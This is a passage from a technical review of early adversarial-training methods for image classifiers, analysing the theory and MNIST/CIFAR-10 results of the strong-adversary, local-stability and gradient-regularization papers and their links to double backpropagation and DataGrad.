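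The formal proof uses Rademacher's theorem, which guarantees that a Lipschitz function has a gradient almost everywhere. It takes the comparison of slopes from a lemma in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2012), a study of how to infer an expert's goals from the expert's behaviour. Csaba Szepesvári also co-wrote the strong-adversary paper. In the 2012 paper, the maximum was over actions instead of perturbations, and kinks appeared wherever the best action switched.

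The result is close to one that John Danskin published in 1967, in a book on the allocation of weapons. Danskin's theorem assumes that the set of allowed changes is compact, as a norm ball is, and that the gradient with respect to θ varies continuously. The rate at which the maximum rises as θ moves in a direction h is then

L′(θ; h) = max over all worst changes r∗ of ⟨∇_θ f(r∗, θ), h⟩

When there is a single worst change, this reduces to the formula in Proposition 3. In 2017, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* used Danskin's theorem to justify the same step in its training method. It added a corollary that, for any worst-case change, moving the parameters against the loss gradient at that change lowers the worst-case loss, as long as the gradient isn't zero.

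The corollary is false, as Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed with a counterexample. The trouble comes from ties. Suppose a network has two parameters, a and b, and two changes to an image are equally harmful when both parameters are zero:

- loss under change A = 1 + a + 2b
- loss under change B = 1 + a − 2b

An attack that finds only change A gives the gradient (1, 2). A step of size s against it moves the parameters to (−s, −2s). The loss under A falls to 1 − 5s, but the loss under B rises to 1 + 3s, so the worst-case loss rises however small the step is. Moving along (−1, 0) would have lowered both. The published proof of the corollary shows that the worst-case loss rises when the parameters move along the gradient, and concludes that it must fall when they move the opposite way. That inference is sound for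 a smooth function, but at a kink a function can rise in both directions, as the worst-case loss does here.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which adapts the counterexample's lesson to text classifiers, draws the practical conclusion that the best update depends on all the worst changes together. Latorre and colleagues used this idea to build a method that combines several adversarial examples to choose each update. Early in training on CIFAR-10, it gained robustness faster than the usual training with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small gradient steps and projects back onto the perturbation set after each. But PGD training still did better on networks with rectified linear units and batch normalization, two very common components, and Latorre and colleagues wrote that current theory could not explain why.

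The counterexample does not contradict Proposition 3, because the proposition covers only "almost every" θ₀, which leaves out the kinks. This exclusion makes little difference in practice. If b starts at 0.01 instead of zero, change A is the only worst change and the proposition applies, but a step of size 0.1 still raises the worst-case loss from 1.02 to 1.28, and only much smaller steps lower it.

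The proposition also has a gap, because it assumes only that f is differentiable almost everywhere, while its proof needs f to be differentiable in θ at the worst change. For f(r, θ) = −|r − θ|, the worst change is always r = θ, where f has a kink and is not differentiable. Rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, give a network's loss many kinks. The saddle-point paper argues that training will never meet these points because they make up a negligible share of the space. That would be convincing if the inputs were random, but an attack looks for inputs that maximize the loss, and a maximum can lie on a kink.

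Both results also require a true maximizer, and practice departs further from theory on this point. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that Danskin's theorem "does not strictly apply" when an attack solves the inner problem only approximately, but says that training still seems to work well against the kind of perturbation it uses. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) is more cautious. It warns that a poor solution to the inner problem can make the parameter update misleading, and notes that people usually stop the attack early.

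The saddle-point paper handles a multi-step attack that reaches a local peak of the loss by applying the theorem to a smaller set of changes, on which that peak is the highest point. This argument generally doesn't cover the single linearized step in the strong-adversary paper, because that step generally doesn't reach even a local peak. Each small training update lowers the loss on the perturbed images that the attack produced, but whether it also lowers the worst-case loss depends on how good the linearization is and has to be tested by experiment.

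### Perturbing a hidden layer

Huang and colleagues also proposed an adversary that works inside the network. They divided a deep network into lower layers, N_rep, which turn the image into a more useful representation, and upper layers, N_cal, which classify that representation. The adversary changes the output of the lower layers:

min over both parts of Σᵢ max over ‖rᵢ‖ ≤ c of L(N_cal(N_rep(xᵢ) + rᵢ), yᵢ)

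The training loop is nearly the same. It runs the image forward to the chosen layer, computes the harmful direction there, adds a perturbation in that direction, and continues to the output. Backpropagation then updates both parts of the network.

In *Learning With Adversary*, the variant reached 76.7% accuracy under the class-probability attack, against 70.1% for Goodfellow's method, on a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. In a later draft, on a network with hidden layers of 200 and 500 units, it reached 64.6%, against 71.1% for Goodfellow's method. On CIFAR-10 it reached 56.0%, against 74.6% for Goodfellow's method, and it also had the lowest accuracy on clean images.

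This may be because the tests limit changes to pixels, while training limits changes to hidden values, and nothing in the objective ties the two limits together. The lower layers may magnify a small change to the pixels into a hidden change far larger than c, and the objective doesn't penalize this. The network can also make the adversary harmless without becoming more robust. If the lower layers multiply their output by ten and the next layer divides its weights by ten, the network computes the same function as before, but a hidden change of length c has only a tenth of its former effect. This doesn't work against an adversary that changes the pixels, because the network can't rescale the image.

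### Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Huang and colleagues said that earlier studies had measured robustness on adversarial examples made for a different network, one trained on clean data. They argued that a convincing test has to attack the network being tested, so they generated new examples for every network with each of their three attacks. They also kept one fixed set, made from an ordinarily trained network, for comparison.

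The MNIST experiments used 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The table gives the accuracy of networks with two hidden layers, as reported in a draft between the first and final versions. All perturbations have a Euclidean length of 1.5. Dropout is a common regularization method that switches off random units during training.

| Training method | Clean images | Fixed set | Sign attack | Loss-gradient attack | Class-probability attack |
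|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.0% | 32.0% | 18.7% | 8.5% | 7.3% |
| Dropout | 98.3% | 33.7% | 23.3% | 11.5% | 8.8% |
| Goodfellow's method | 99.1% | 95.5% | 92.8% | 72.4% | 71.1% |
| Strong adversary | 99.0% | 97.2% | 93.9% | 86.1% | 85.4% |
| Strong adversary, hidden layer | 98.6% | 79.7% | 81.9% | 67.3% | 64.6% |

How robust Goodfellow's method looked depended on the test. Its accuracy was 95.5% on the fixed set, but 24 points lower when the attacker used the network's own class probabilities. Training with the strong adversary lost about 12 points in the same comparison. It also barely reduced accuracy on clean digits, and Huang and colleagues remarked that they saw no trade-off between robustness and accuracy on MNIST.

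For CIFAR-10, "Learning with a Strong Adversary" used a larger network with six convolutional and three fully connected layers, and limited the perturbations to a Euclidean length of 0.5. In the same draft, dropout alone gave 88.1% accuracy on clean images and 46.6% under the class-probability attack. Here, adding the strong adversary to dropout lowered clean accuracy slightly, to 86.7%, and raised accuracy under attack to 75.5%.

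The comparison with Goodfellow's method changed considerably between versions. These are the accuracies under the class-probability attack, the strongest in the paper:

| Test | Version | Goodfellow's method | Strong adversary | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | First | 70.1% | 85.7% | 15.6 |
| | Intermediate | 71.1% | 85.4% | 14.3 |
| | Final | 83.6% | 86.2% | 2.6 |
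| MNIST, LeNet | Intermediate | 88.92% | 95.57% | 6.65 |
| | Final | 90.35% | 96.27% | 5.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | Intermediate | 74.6% | 75.5% | 0.9 |
| | Final | 73.4% | 75.0% | 1.6 |

On the two-layer network, the strong adversary's result barely changed between drafts, while Goodfellow's method gained more than 12 points. The most likely explanation is that the earlier drafts compared the new method with a poorly tuned version of the old one. The advantage on LeNet held up much better, with the strong adversary cutting the error under attack from 9.65% to 3.73%. The 1.6-point difference on CIFAR-10 is small enough that variation between training runs might explain it, and the results give only one figure for each method.

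Even the LeNet result doesn't show that the min-max objective was responsible. Unlike the new method, Goodfellow's published method keeps the clean images in the loss and trains on max-norm perturbations. The strong-adversary networks were trained and tested on Euclidean perturbations. In the intermediate draft, their lead on LeNet was 6.65 points under the Euclidean class-probability attack but only about 1 point under the sign attack, which is closer to what Goodfellow's networks had trained on. The sign attack did less damage overall and so left less room for a difference, but the pattern fits a simpler explanation, that each network best resists the kind of perturbation it was trained on. Training a network on Euclidean perturbations while keeping the clean images in the loss would have separated the two explanations.

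All three attacks also rely on a single linearization at the original image. An attacker who recomputes the slopes as the image changes may find errors that these attacks miss, so each percentage is an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy at that radius.

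## What did the local-stability paper propose, and what did it find?

In *Understanding adversarial training*, posted in November 2015, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban set out to explain why training on adversarial examples had worked. Shaham was then a doctoral student in statistics at Yale University, and Negahban was one of Shaham's supervisors. The three argued that such training makes a network locally stable, meaning its predictions stay consistent within a small ball around each training point. They compared adversarial training to dropout, which practitioners knew to be a good regularizer before anyone had rigorously connected it to a form of ridge regression.

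Their mathematics came from robust optimization, and they cited the equivalences for regression and support vector machines as precedents.

### The training procedure

Shaham and colleagues give each training point xᵢ its own uncertainty set Uᵢ, which contains the inputs that the adversary may put in its place:

min_θ Σᵢ max over x̃ᵢ in Uᵢ of L(θ, x̃ᵢ, yᵢ)

If Uᵢ is a norm ball around xᵢ, this is the min-max problem in its usual form. To solve it approximately, they alternate one step up the loss on the inputs with one step down the loss on the parameters:

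1. Hold θ fixed and compute the input gradient, g = ∇ₓL, for each example in a small batch.
2. Move each input to the point in its uncertainty set where the linearized loss is highest.
3. Hold the moved inputs fixed and take one gradient step on θ to lower the loss on them.
4. Discard the moved inputs and return to the original training data for the next batch.

The clean data serve only as starting points for the perturbations. The parameters never receive an update from the loss on an unaltered image.

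### The step for each norm

For a norm ball of radius ε, the second step looks for the change Δ that maximizes ⟨g, Δ⟩, which is the problem that defines the dual norm. Its solutions are:

- **Max norm:** Δ = ε · sign(g), which is FGSM.
- **Euclidean norm:** Δ = εg/‖g‖₂.
- **Sum of absolute values:** Δₖ = ε · sign(gₖ) for the pixel k with the largest |gₖ|, with no change to any other pixel.

Shaham and colleagues concluded that the training loss of Goodfellow and colleagues was "in fact a special case" of their algorithm. This holds for the perturbation but not for the whole loss, because Goodfellow's loss gives the clean image half the weight and Shaham's gives it none.

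### Projected gradient descent, mentioned but not run

Shaham and colleagues said the inner problem was intractable to solve exactly, but they named two methods that could search for a better solution than a single step would find. One was L-BFGS, which uses recent gradients to estimate how the loss curves. The other was projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Madry and colleagues based their training method on nineteen months later.

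They ran neither. They chose the single step because it only doubles training time, with one backward pass per update for the input gradient and another for the parameters. An attack with k steps needs k + 1 passes, so training with ten steps would take about eleven times as long as usual. Bai, Luo and colleagues, in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), report that PGD training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

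A one-pixel example shows what the extra steps can buy. Suppose that changing the pixel by δ gives a loss of

L(δ) = 1 + δ − 5δ²

and that the adversary may choose any δ between −0.3 and 0.3. The slope at zero is 1, so the single step goes all the way to δ = 0.3, where the linear approximation predicts a loss of 1.3. The actual loss there is 0.85, which is lower than the loss on the clean image. An attack that moves by 0.05 and recomputes the slope each time stops at δ = 0.1, where the loss reaches its true maximum of 1.05.

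In this case, the single step would produce an easier image than the original. The network would train on that image instead of the original, because the algorithm leaves clean images out of the loss.

The mention of PGD shows that a multi-step inner search was suggested in print in 2015. That suggestion was far from a method, because it did not specify the number or size of the steps, or show whether the result would be worth the extra computation.

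### Restricting the adversary to plausible images

Because an uncertainty set can take shapes other than a ball, Shaham and colleagues could connect their framework to a 2011 method unrelated to attackers. In *The Manifold Tangent Classifier*, Rifai, Dauphin and colleagues started from the hypothesis that real data lie close to a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the input. Most ways of changing the 784 pixels of a handwritten 3 produce something that nobody would write, but shifting or rotating the digit slightly gives another plausible 3, so those changes move the image along the surface. The tangent plane at an image is the flat approximation to the surface there.

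To estimate the tangent directions, Rifai and colleagues trained a contractive auto-encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of features and then reconstructs the image from them. The training loss penalizes both reconstruction errors and the features' sensitivity to changes in the image. The features therefore remain sensitive mainly to the differences needed to tell training images apart. A singular value decomposition of the features' Jacobian, the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the pixels, then gives the directions in which the features change most. On MNIST, these were mostly small shifts and rotations.

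Rifai and colleagues then trained a classifier with an added penalty:

Ω(x) = Σ over u in Bₓ of ‖(∂o/∂x)u‖²

Here o is the network's output and Bₓ is the set of tangent directions at x. The penalty is large if a small move along the surface changes the output a lot. With 15 directions per image, the penalty reduced MNIST test error to 0.81%, from 1.04% for a network with the same pre-training but no tangent penalty.

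Shaham and colleagues derived a similar quantity from an adversary. They restricted the uncertainty set to points on the surface within a Euclidean distance r of x, linearized the loss, and replaced the surface with its tangent plane. Let P be the projection onto that plane. Since ⟨g, Δ⟩ = ⟨Pg, Δ⟩ for every change Δ in the plane, the Euclidean case above gives

Δ = r · Pg/‖Pg‖₂, which raises the linearized loss by r‖Pg‖₂

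If the slopes are g = (2, −3, 6) and r = 0.1, an unrestricted Euclidean adversary can raise the loss by 0.7. If the tangent plane contains only changes to the first two pixels, then Pg = (2, −3, 0), and an adversary restricted to that plane can raise the loss by only 0.36.

Shaham and colleagues concluded that the manifold tangent classifier is also a form of robust optimization, but their derivation supports only an analogy. Rifai and colleagues penalize the squared change in the network's output, whereas the adversary's gain depends on the slope of the loss and is not squared. The two are still related. The tangent directions are perpendicular and have length 1, so the chain rule and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which an inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, give

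r‖Pg‖₂ ≤ r‖∂L/∂o‖₂ · √Ω(x)

A small penalty therefore limits what the adversary can gain along the surface, as long as the loss is not too sensitive to the output. But the penalty can be large even when the adversary gains little. Under cross-entropy, for example, probability can move from one wrong class to another without changing the loss, and the penalty would still include that movement.

An adversary confined to the surface is also much weaker than one that can move anywhere in the ball. If the input gradient pointed in a random direction, only about 14% of its length would lie in a 15-dimensional plane within the 784-dimensional input space. Training against such an adversary could easily leave a network exposed to FGSM, whose changes need not resemble anything a person would write. Shaham and colleagues did not test this version, and used only the three norm balls in their experiments.

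Later researchers returned to the link between tangent directions and adversarial training. *Semi-supervised Learning with GANs* (2017) uses an image-generating network to estimate the tangent directions and penalizes changes in the classifier's output along them. It then extends the penalty to small changes in all directions, which makes it similar to virtual adversarial training. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) uses estimated tangent planes in adversarial training. To estimate them, it slightly varies each internal coordinate of an auto-encoder, decodes the results into images, and uses the main direction of difference among those images as a tangent.

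### Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Shaham and colleagues compared their algorithm with ordinary training, but not with Goodfellow's mixed loss. They used a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers for MNIST, and a version of VGG, a deeper convolutional network, for CIFAR-10. They trained each network once in the ordinary way and attacked it with the one-step perturbations for all three norms. They kept only the attacks that turned a correct answer on a test image into a wrong one, which left 1,203 adversarial examples for MNIST and 1,712 for CIFAR-10. Then they retrained the networks with their algorithm, using a different norm each time.

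| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, adversarial set | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, adversarial set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.09% | 0% | 90.79% | 0% |
| Sum of absolute values | 99.16% | 33.83% | 91.11% | 56.31% |
| Euclidean norm | 99.28% | 76.55% | 91.04% | 59.92% |
| Max norm | 99.33% | 79.96% | 91.36% | 65.01% |

The zeros occur because Shaham and colleagues kept only examples that had fooled the ordinary network. The other adversarial figures measure how well each retrained network resisted attacks aimed at a different network, the kind of test that Huang and colleagues had warned against. The 79.96% therefore does not estimate how often the max-norm network would withstand attacks aimed at it directly.

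Max-norm training gave the best result in every column. This doesn't show that the max norm is best in general. The account of the experiments gives no training radii, so the networks may have faced adversaries of unequal strength. The sets also pool examples from all three norms, so the totals don't show whether each network did best against the kind of perturbation it was trained on.

In a further experiment, Shaham and colleagues attacked each network directly, generating new FGSM examples from its own parameters and plotting its accuracy as ε increased. On both data sets, all three retrained networks were more accurate under attack than the ordinary one. The networks trained on Euclidean and single-pixel changes had not seen FGSM perturbations in training, so some of their robustness must have carried over from one norm to another.

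These curves are better evidence than the fixed sets, but they cover only a one-step attack, which is also the attack used to train the max-norm network. Bai and colleagues note that networks trained with FGSM can remain vulnerable to multi-step attacks.

The attack based on the sum of absolute values made the ordinary MNIST network misclassify several digits after changing a single pixel in each. It finds the pixel from one gradient, without trying all 784. Shaham and colleagues presented this as a by-product of their work.

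Shaham and colleagues gave more weight to accuracy on clean images, which rose in all six comparisons. Max-norm training reduced errors from 91 to 67 on the 10,000 MNIST test images, and from 921 to 864 on CIFAR-10, also with 10,000 test images. Goodfellow and colleagues had also seen fewer errors on clean digits, and Shaham and colleagues took the gains as further evidence that adversarial training acts as a regularizer. However, Huang and colleagues found a small loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

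The CIFAR-10 gain is modest next to the apparent gain from flipping images, a standard technique. Shaham and colleagues had turned off the part of the public VGG code that flips half the images in each batch. Sergey Zagoruyko, who wrote the code, had reported 92.45% accuracy with flipping on. If flipping accounts for the whole difference between that figure and their baseline, it added about 1.7 points, compared with 0.6 for max-norm training. The two techniques might work well together, but the experiments did not combine them.

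The retrained CIFAR-10 networks needed about as many passes through the data as the ordinary network, so training took roughly twice as much computation in total. Shaham and colleagues put their scripts online.

### Publication in 2018

The local-stability paper appeared in the journal *Neurocomputing* in 2018, after Madry and colleagues had posted the saddle-point paper. Shaham and colleagues changed "neural nets" in the subtitle to "supervised models" for the journal version. The broader term suits the framework, which needs only a loss that has a gradient with respect to both the input and the parameters.

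## What did the gradient-regularization paper propose, and what did it find?

Lyu and colleagues, at Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University, showed that training against small worst-case changes to the input has approximately the same effect as penalizing the input gradient. The penalty depends on the norm used to measure the changes, and FGSM corresponds to one choice of norm. In their experiments, they trained on perturbed inputs rather than computing the penalty. They were mainly interested in accuracy on ordinary test images and tested robustness only with random noise.

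### From the worst case to a gradient penalty

The derivation starts from the min-max problem for one example. Write δ for the change and σ for its limit, and measure the change by the norm with exponent p:

min_θ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ σ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

With g = ∇ₓL, linearization replaces the loss with L(θ, x, y) + ⟨g, δ⟩, so the adversary only has to maximize ⟨g, δ⟩. The best change has length exactly σ, because scaling up a shorter one would raise the loss further. Lyu and colleagues therefore treat the limit as an equality and use a Lagrange multiplier. At the best change, g must equal some multiple μ of the gradient of the norm. For p strictly between 1 and infinity, this means that each δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ, and that

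|gᵢ| = μ(|δᵢ|/σ)^(p−1)

Raising both sides to the power p∗ = p/(p − 1) and adding up the coordinates gives

Σᵢ|gᵢ|^p∗ = μ^p∗ · Σᵢ(|δᵢ|/σ)^p = μ^p∗

The last sum equals 1 because δ has length σ. So μ is ‖g‖∗, the norm of g with exponent p∗, which is the dual norm. Solving for the change gives

δᵢ = σ · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ|/‖g‖∗)^(1/(p−1))

With this change, ⟨g, δ⟩ equals σ‖g‖∗, and the training problem becomes

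**min_θ L(θ, x, y) + σ‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖∗**

A gradient penalty, a term that grows with the norm of the input gradient, has replaced the adversary. For example, if the slopes are g = (2, −3, 6), the limit is 0.1 and p = 3, then p∗ = 1.5 and the dual norm is 8.02. The best change is (0.050, −0.061, 0.086), which raises the linearized loss by 0.802. The increase would be 0.7 with the Euclidean norm and 1.1 with the max norm.

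Lyu and colleagues justify the linearization by arguing that an exact solution is hard to find even for linear regression, where the adversary has to maximize a convex function. Their example has several outputs, but with a single output the exact worst case is the size of the error plus σ times the dual norm of the weights, a result already known in robust optimization.

### Three choices of norm

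For the three usual norms, the formula gives the same steps that Shaham and colleagues derived. As p approaches infinity, the exponent 1/(p − 1) approaches zero and the step becomes FGSM, with a penalty of σ‖g‖₁. The penalty is σ‖g‖∞ for p = 1 and σ‖g‖₂ for p = 2. (The printed formula for the p = 1 step omits the absolute value and the sign, so it would miss the steepest pixel if its slope is negative.)

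Lyu and colleagues preferred p = 2, which they called standard gradient regularization, because it treats all directions alike. For example, the p = 2 penalty is the same for the gradients (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), which both have Euclidean length 1, but the FGSM penalty is 41% larger for the second and the p = 1 penalty is 29% smaller. They suspected that this unevenness could hurt performance, especially after preprocessing that makes the data look Gaussian. They also objected that the p = 1 penalty acts on only one coordinate at a time.

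Lyu and colleagues also magnified the p = 2 perturbations of MNIST digits tenfold. Some of the resulting images looked like other digits, with a 2 turning into a 7, a 3 into an 8 and a 6 into a 5. For a network that ends in a softmax, which converts scores into probabilities, the input gradient is the sum of the gradients of the class scores, each weighted by the error in that class's probability. If the network confuses two digits, the perturbation erases strokes of the correct one and adds strokes of the other. They suggested that adversarial examples transfer between networks because such changes are meaningful, but their evidence is a single row of ten digits from one network.

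### The link to Gaussian noise

The case p = 2 also has a second-order analysis, which connects it to the older practice of adding random noise to training images. A second-order Taylor expansion adds the term ½δᵀHδ to the loss, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. If q is the probability of the correct class, the cross-entropy loss is −log q, and differentiating it twice gives

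H = ggᵀ − ∇²q/q

Lyu and colleagues keep ggᵀ and drop ∇²q/q, the curvature of the probability itself. They do this through the Gauss–Newton approximation, a standard shortcut for Hessians. Substituting δ = σg/‖g‖₂ then gives

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + σ‖g‖₂ + ½σ²‖g‖₂²

If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel replaces the adversary, the first-order effects average to zero and the expected loss is about L(x) + ½σ² · tr(H), where tr(H) is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. Dropping the same curvature term reduces tr(H) to ‖g‖₂², so the noise adds ½σ²‖g‖₂², which is also the last term of the adversary's expansion. The adversary also adds σ‖g‖₂, which is larger than that shared term whenever σ‖g‖₂ is below 2.

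The dropped curvature can be most of the total, even in a model with no hidden layers. In logistic regression with weights w, where q is the probability the model gives the correct label, the true Hessian is q(1 − q)wwᵀ and the approximation ggᵀ is (1 − q)²wwᵀ. When q is 0.9, the coefficients are 0.09 and 0.01, so the approximation discards eight-ninths of the curvature. When q is 0.1, they are 0.09 and 0.81, so the approximation is nine times the true value.

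These errors cancel on average if the model's probabilities are accurate. Among inputs for which the model gives one label 90%, that label is right 90% of the time, so the average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Bishop (1995) used a similar average in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. The noise produces a penalty containing second derivatives, but Bishop showed that, for small noise, those terms vanish at the minimum of the total error. The argument assumes plenty of data and a network flexible enough to learn the average label for each input. A network that has memorized one label per training image, with near certainty, does not meet that condition.

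### Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Training with the penalty directly would require differentiating the input gradient again, this time with respect to the parameters. Lyu and colleagues avoided this by minimizing L(θ, x + δ, y), with δ given by the closed-form solution. Each update used only the perturbed image, as in the other two papers from that November. Lyu and colleagues said this procedure approximately applies the penalty, but Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, were surprised that the earlier paper never compared the two experimentally.

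Most of the experiments used maxout networks, whose hidden units output the largest of several linear functions of their inputs. The architectures came from earlier papers by Goodfellow and co-workers and included dropout. Lyu and colleagues chose σ = 1 for MNIST after trying four values on an older type of network with sigmoid units, and kept it for the maxout networks without further tuning. They scaled σ up to about 2 for CIFAR-10, whose images contain 3,072 values instead of MNIST's 784.

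| Test error on clean images | Dropout only | With FGSM | With p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, maxout | 0.94% | 0.84% | 0.78% |
| MNIST, convolutional maxout | 0.45% | 0.41% | 0.39% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional maxout | 12.93% | not tested | 12.28% |

The 0.78% error was, to their knowledge, the lowest yet for a network that used neither the arrangement of the pixels nor augmented training data. The previous best in their comparison was 0.79%, or one more error in 10,000 images. The sigmoid network's error was 0.93%, slightly below that of the maxout network with dropout alone.

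Adding gradient regularization to dropout lowered the error in every comparison, including on CIFAR-10, where it fell from 14.05% to 13.26% after an earlier stage of training with 40,000 images. But the improvements are small. The convolutional MNIST network made 39 errors instead of 45, and chance alone typically changes a count of that size by about six. The paper reports only one result for each setting.

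Lyu and colleagues also concluded that p = 2 consistently outperformed FGSM, but the evidence for that is weaker. On the convolutional network, their results differ by only two images. The 0.84% for FGSM on the other MNIST network comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who kept the clean images in the loss, so the norm was not the only difference. A footnote adds that FGSM training had since reached 0.78% as well, after changes to the architecture and the stopping rule.

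### Robustness to noise, and the question of danger

Lyu and colleagues measured robustness by adding Gaussian noise to the test images, because a recent theoretical study had related such noise to adversarial examples. The table gives the test error at three noise levels, on a scale where the MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1.

| Network | No noise | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, maxout | 0.94% | 1.14% | 2.42% |
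| MNIST, maxout, p = 2 | 0.78% | 0.83% | 1.29% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.45% | 0.76% | 20.17% |
| MNIST, convolutional, p = 2 | 0.39% | 0.44% | 14.36% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 13.08% | 13.37% | 16.88% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, p = 2 | 12.28% | 12.81% | 16.80% |

Training with perturbations made the networks clearly more resistant to noise on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, although Lyu and colleagues counted both data sets as successes. On CIFAR-10, noise of 0.3 raised the perturbation-trained network's error by 4.5 points and the ordinary network's by 3.8 points, so the perturbation-trained network lost nearly all of the advantage it had without noise.

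Neither result shows how well the networks would resist an attacker. Noise of 0.3 changes an MNIST image by a Euclidean length of about 8.4, but it spreads that change over all 784 dimensions. An attacker would move the image along the gradient, and the noise typically moves it only 0.3 in that direction, less than a third of the perturbation used in training.

Lyu and colleagues used the same geometry to argue that adversarial examples are not much of a threat. They considered a model that can be fooled by a change of length a in one particular direction. Random noise of about the same total length has a standard deviation of only a/√d along that direction, where d is the number of pixels. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so the noise along that direction would have to reach 28 standard deviations to fool the model, which practically never happens.

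They tested the idea on a classifier with a single softmax layer. Noise of 0.01, invisible to the eye, raised the error of their least regularized model by 0.07 percentage points, close to the 0.04 they had predicted. They concluded that it seemed "somewhat over cautious" to claim that adversarial examples could endanger machine-learning models, because such examples would rarely occur naturally.

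That conclusion is reasonable for accidental changes but fails for attacks, as the paper's own measurements show. The average change along the gradient needed to fool this model had a length of 0.27, and random noise of 0.01 has a length of 0.28. A deliberate change of that size would therefore fool the model on roughly half of the digits it classifies correctly, while random noise of the same size causes fewer than one extra error per thousand digits.

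### Double backpropagation

Lyu and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, theirs was "the first general method to penalize the gradient of loss function" with respect to the input in complex models. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun had published such a penalty more than twenty years earlier, in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* (1991), which introduced a training method called double backpropagation. A journal article followed a year later.

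The method adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

L(θ, x, y) + λ‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖₂²

The method is called double backpropagation because it uses two backward passes. The first computes the input gradient, and the second goes back through that calculation to find how each parameter affects the penalty. In their journal article, *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, Drucker and Le Cun (1992) reasoned that small changes to an input should not change the output. They reported significantly better accuracy on several architectures and test sets. The penalty also made the weights smaller, which kept the neurons in their linear range more of the time. LeCun later described the effect as smoother functions that are more robust to small distortions of the input.

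This penalty is almost the p = 2 penalty of 2015. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues treat the two as the same, but double backpropagation squares the gradient norm. Halving a gradient halves the 2015 penalty but cuts the older one to a quarter, so the older penalty penalizes examples with steep gradients relatively more.

The words "general" and "complex" do not save the claim. Drucker and LeCun derived their formulas only for networks with one hidden layer, according to Etmann's *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019), but a general method was available by 1999. Flake and Pearlmutter's *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights* presented J-prop, an algorithm that computes the exact parameter gradient of such penalties for any twice-differentiable feedforward model, in a constant multiple of the time for an ordinary gradient. The paper lists double backpropagation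 as a special case.

Lyu and colleagues cite a paper by Bishop that is close to their own proposal. They cite it for the link between noise and the trace of the Hessian, but its main result is a penalty on the first derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. Bishop recommended minimizing this penalty directly as a practical alternative to adding noise. Lyu and colleagues do not cite Drucker and LeCun.

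The priority claim is therefore wrong, but the 2015 derivation, which starts from an adversary, showed which penalty matches each limit on the adversary's changes, including the ℓ1 penalty that matches FGSM. Drucker and LeCun wanted better generalization and chose the Euclidean norm without considering an adversary. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, still knew of no published analysis of double backpropagation as a defence against attacks.

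### DataGrad and the 2016 unification

Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, trained with the penalty itself. Their framework, DataGrad, minimizes L + λR(∇ₓL), where R can be any of a wide range of penalty functions. The gradient of R with respect to the parameters is hard to compute because it involves a second derivative for every pair of a parameter and a pixel, and a large network has far too many pairs to list.

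The calculation needs only one weighted sum of those second derivatives, however. Let v be the gradient of R, evaluated at the current input gradient. The required sum is the rate at which ∇_θL changes as the image moves along v, and the difference between two ordinary gradients approximates it:

∇_θR ≈ [∇_θL(x + φv) − ∇_θL(x)]/φ

Here φ is a small step size. If R is the ℓ1 norm, then v is sign(∇ₓL) and the image x + φv is an FGSM example. The whole update takes two forward and two backward passes.

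A model with one parameter θ and one pixel x illustrates the approximation. Let L = (θx − 1)², with θ = 2 and x = 1. The input gradient is 4, so v = 1, and the exact derivative of the penalty with respect to θ is 6. Increasing x from 1 to 1.1 raises the ordinary parameter gradient from 2 to 2.64, which gives an estimate of 0.64/0.1 = 6.4. With a step of 0.01, the estimate is 6.04.

Adding the penalty, with its weight λ, to the ordinary loss gives a combined gradient of

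(1 − λ/φ) · ∇_θL(x) + (λ/φ) · ∇_θL(x + φv)

This formula unifies the earlier methods. If λ is half of φ, both images get a weight of one half, as in the mixed loss of Goodfellow and colleagues. If λ equals φ, the clean image drops out, leaving the updates used by Nøkland, by Huang and colleagues, and by Lyu and colleagues. If λ is larger than φ, the clean image gets a negative weight, which no mixture of clean and perturbed images can reproduce.

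Ororbia and colleagues concluded that the earlier methods were optimizing the DataGrad objective. This is true only to the extent that the finite difference is accurate, and the earlier methods did not use small steps. With a large step, the difference also depends on the curvature of the loss between the two images, so training on perturbed inputs can differ from applying a true gradient penalty.

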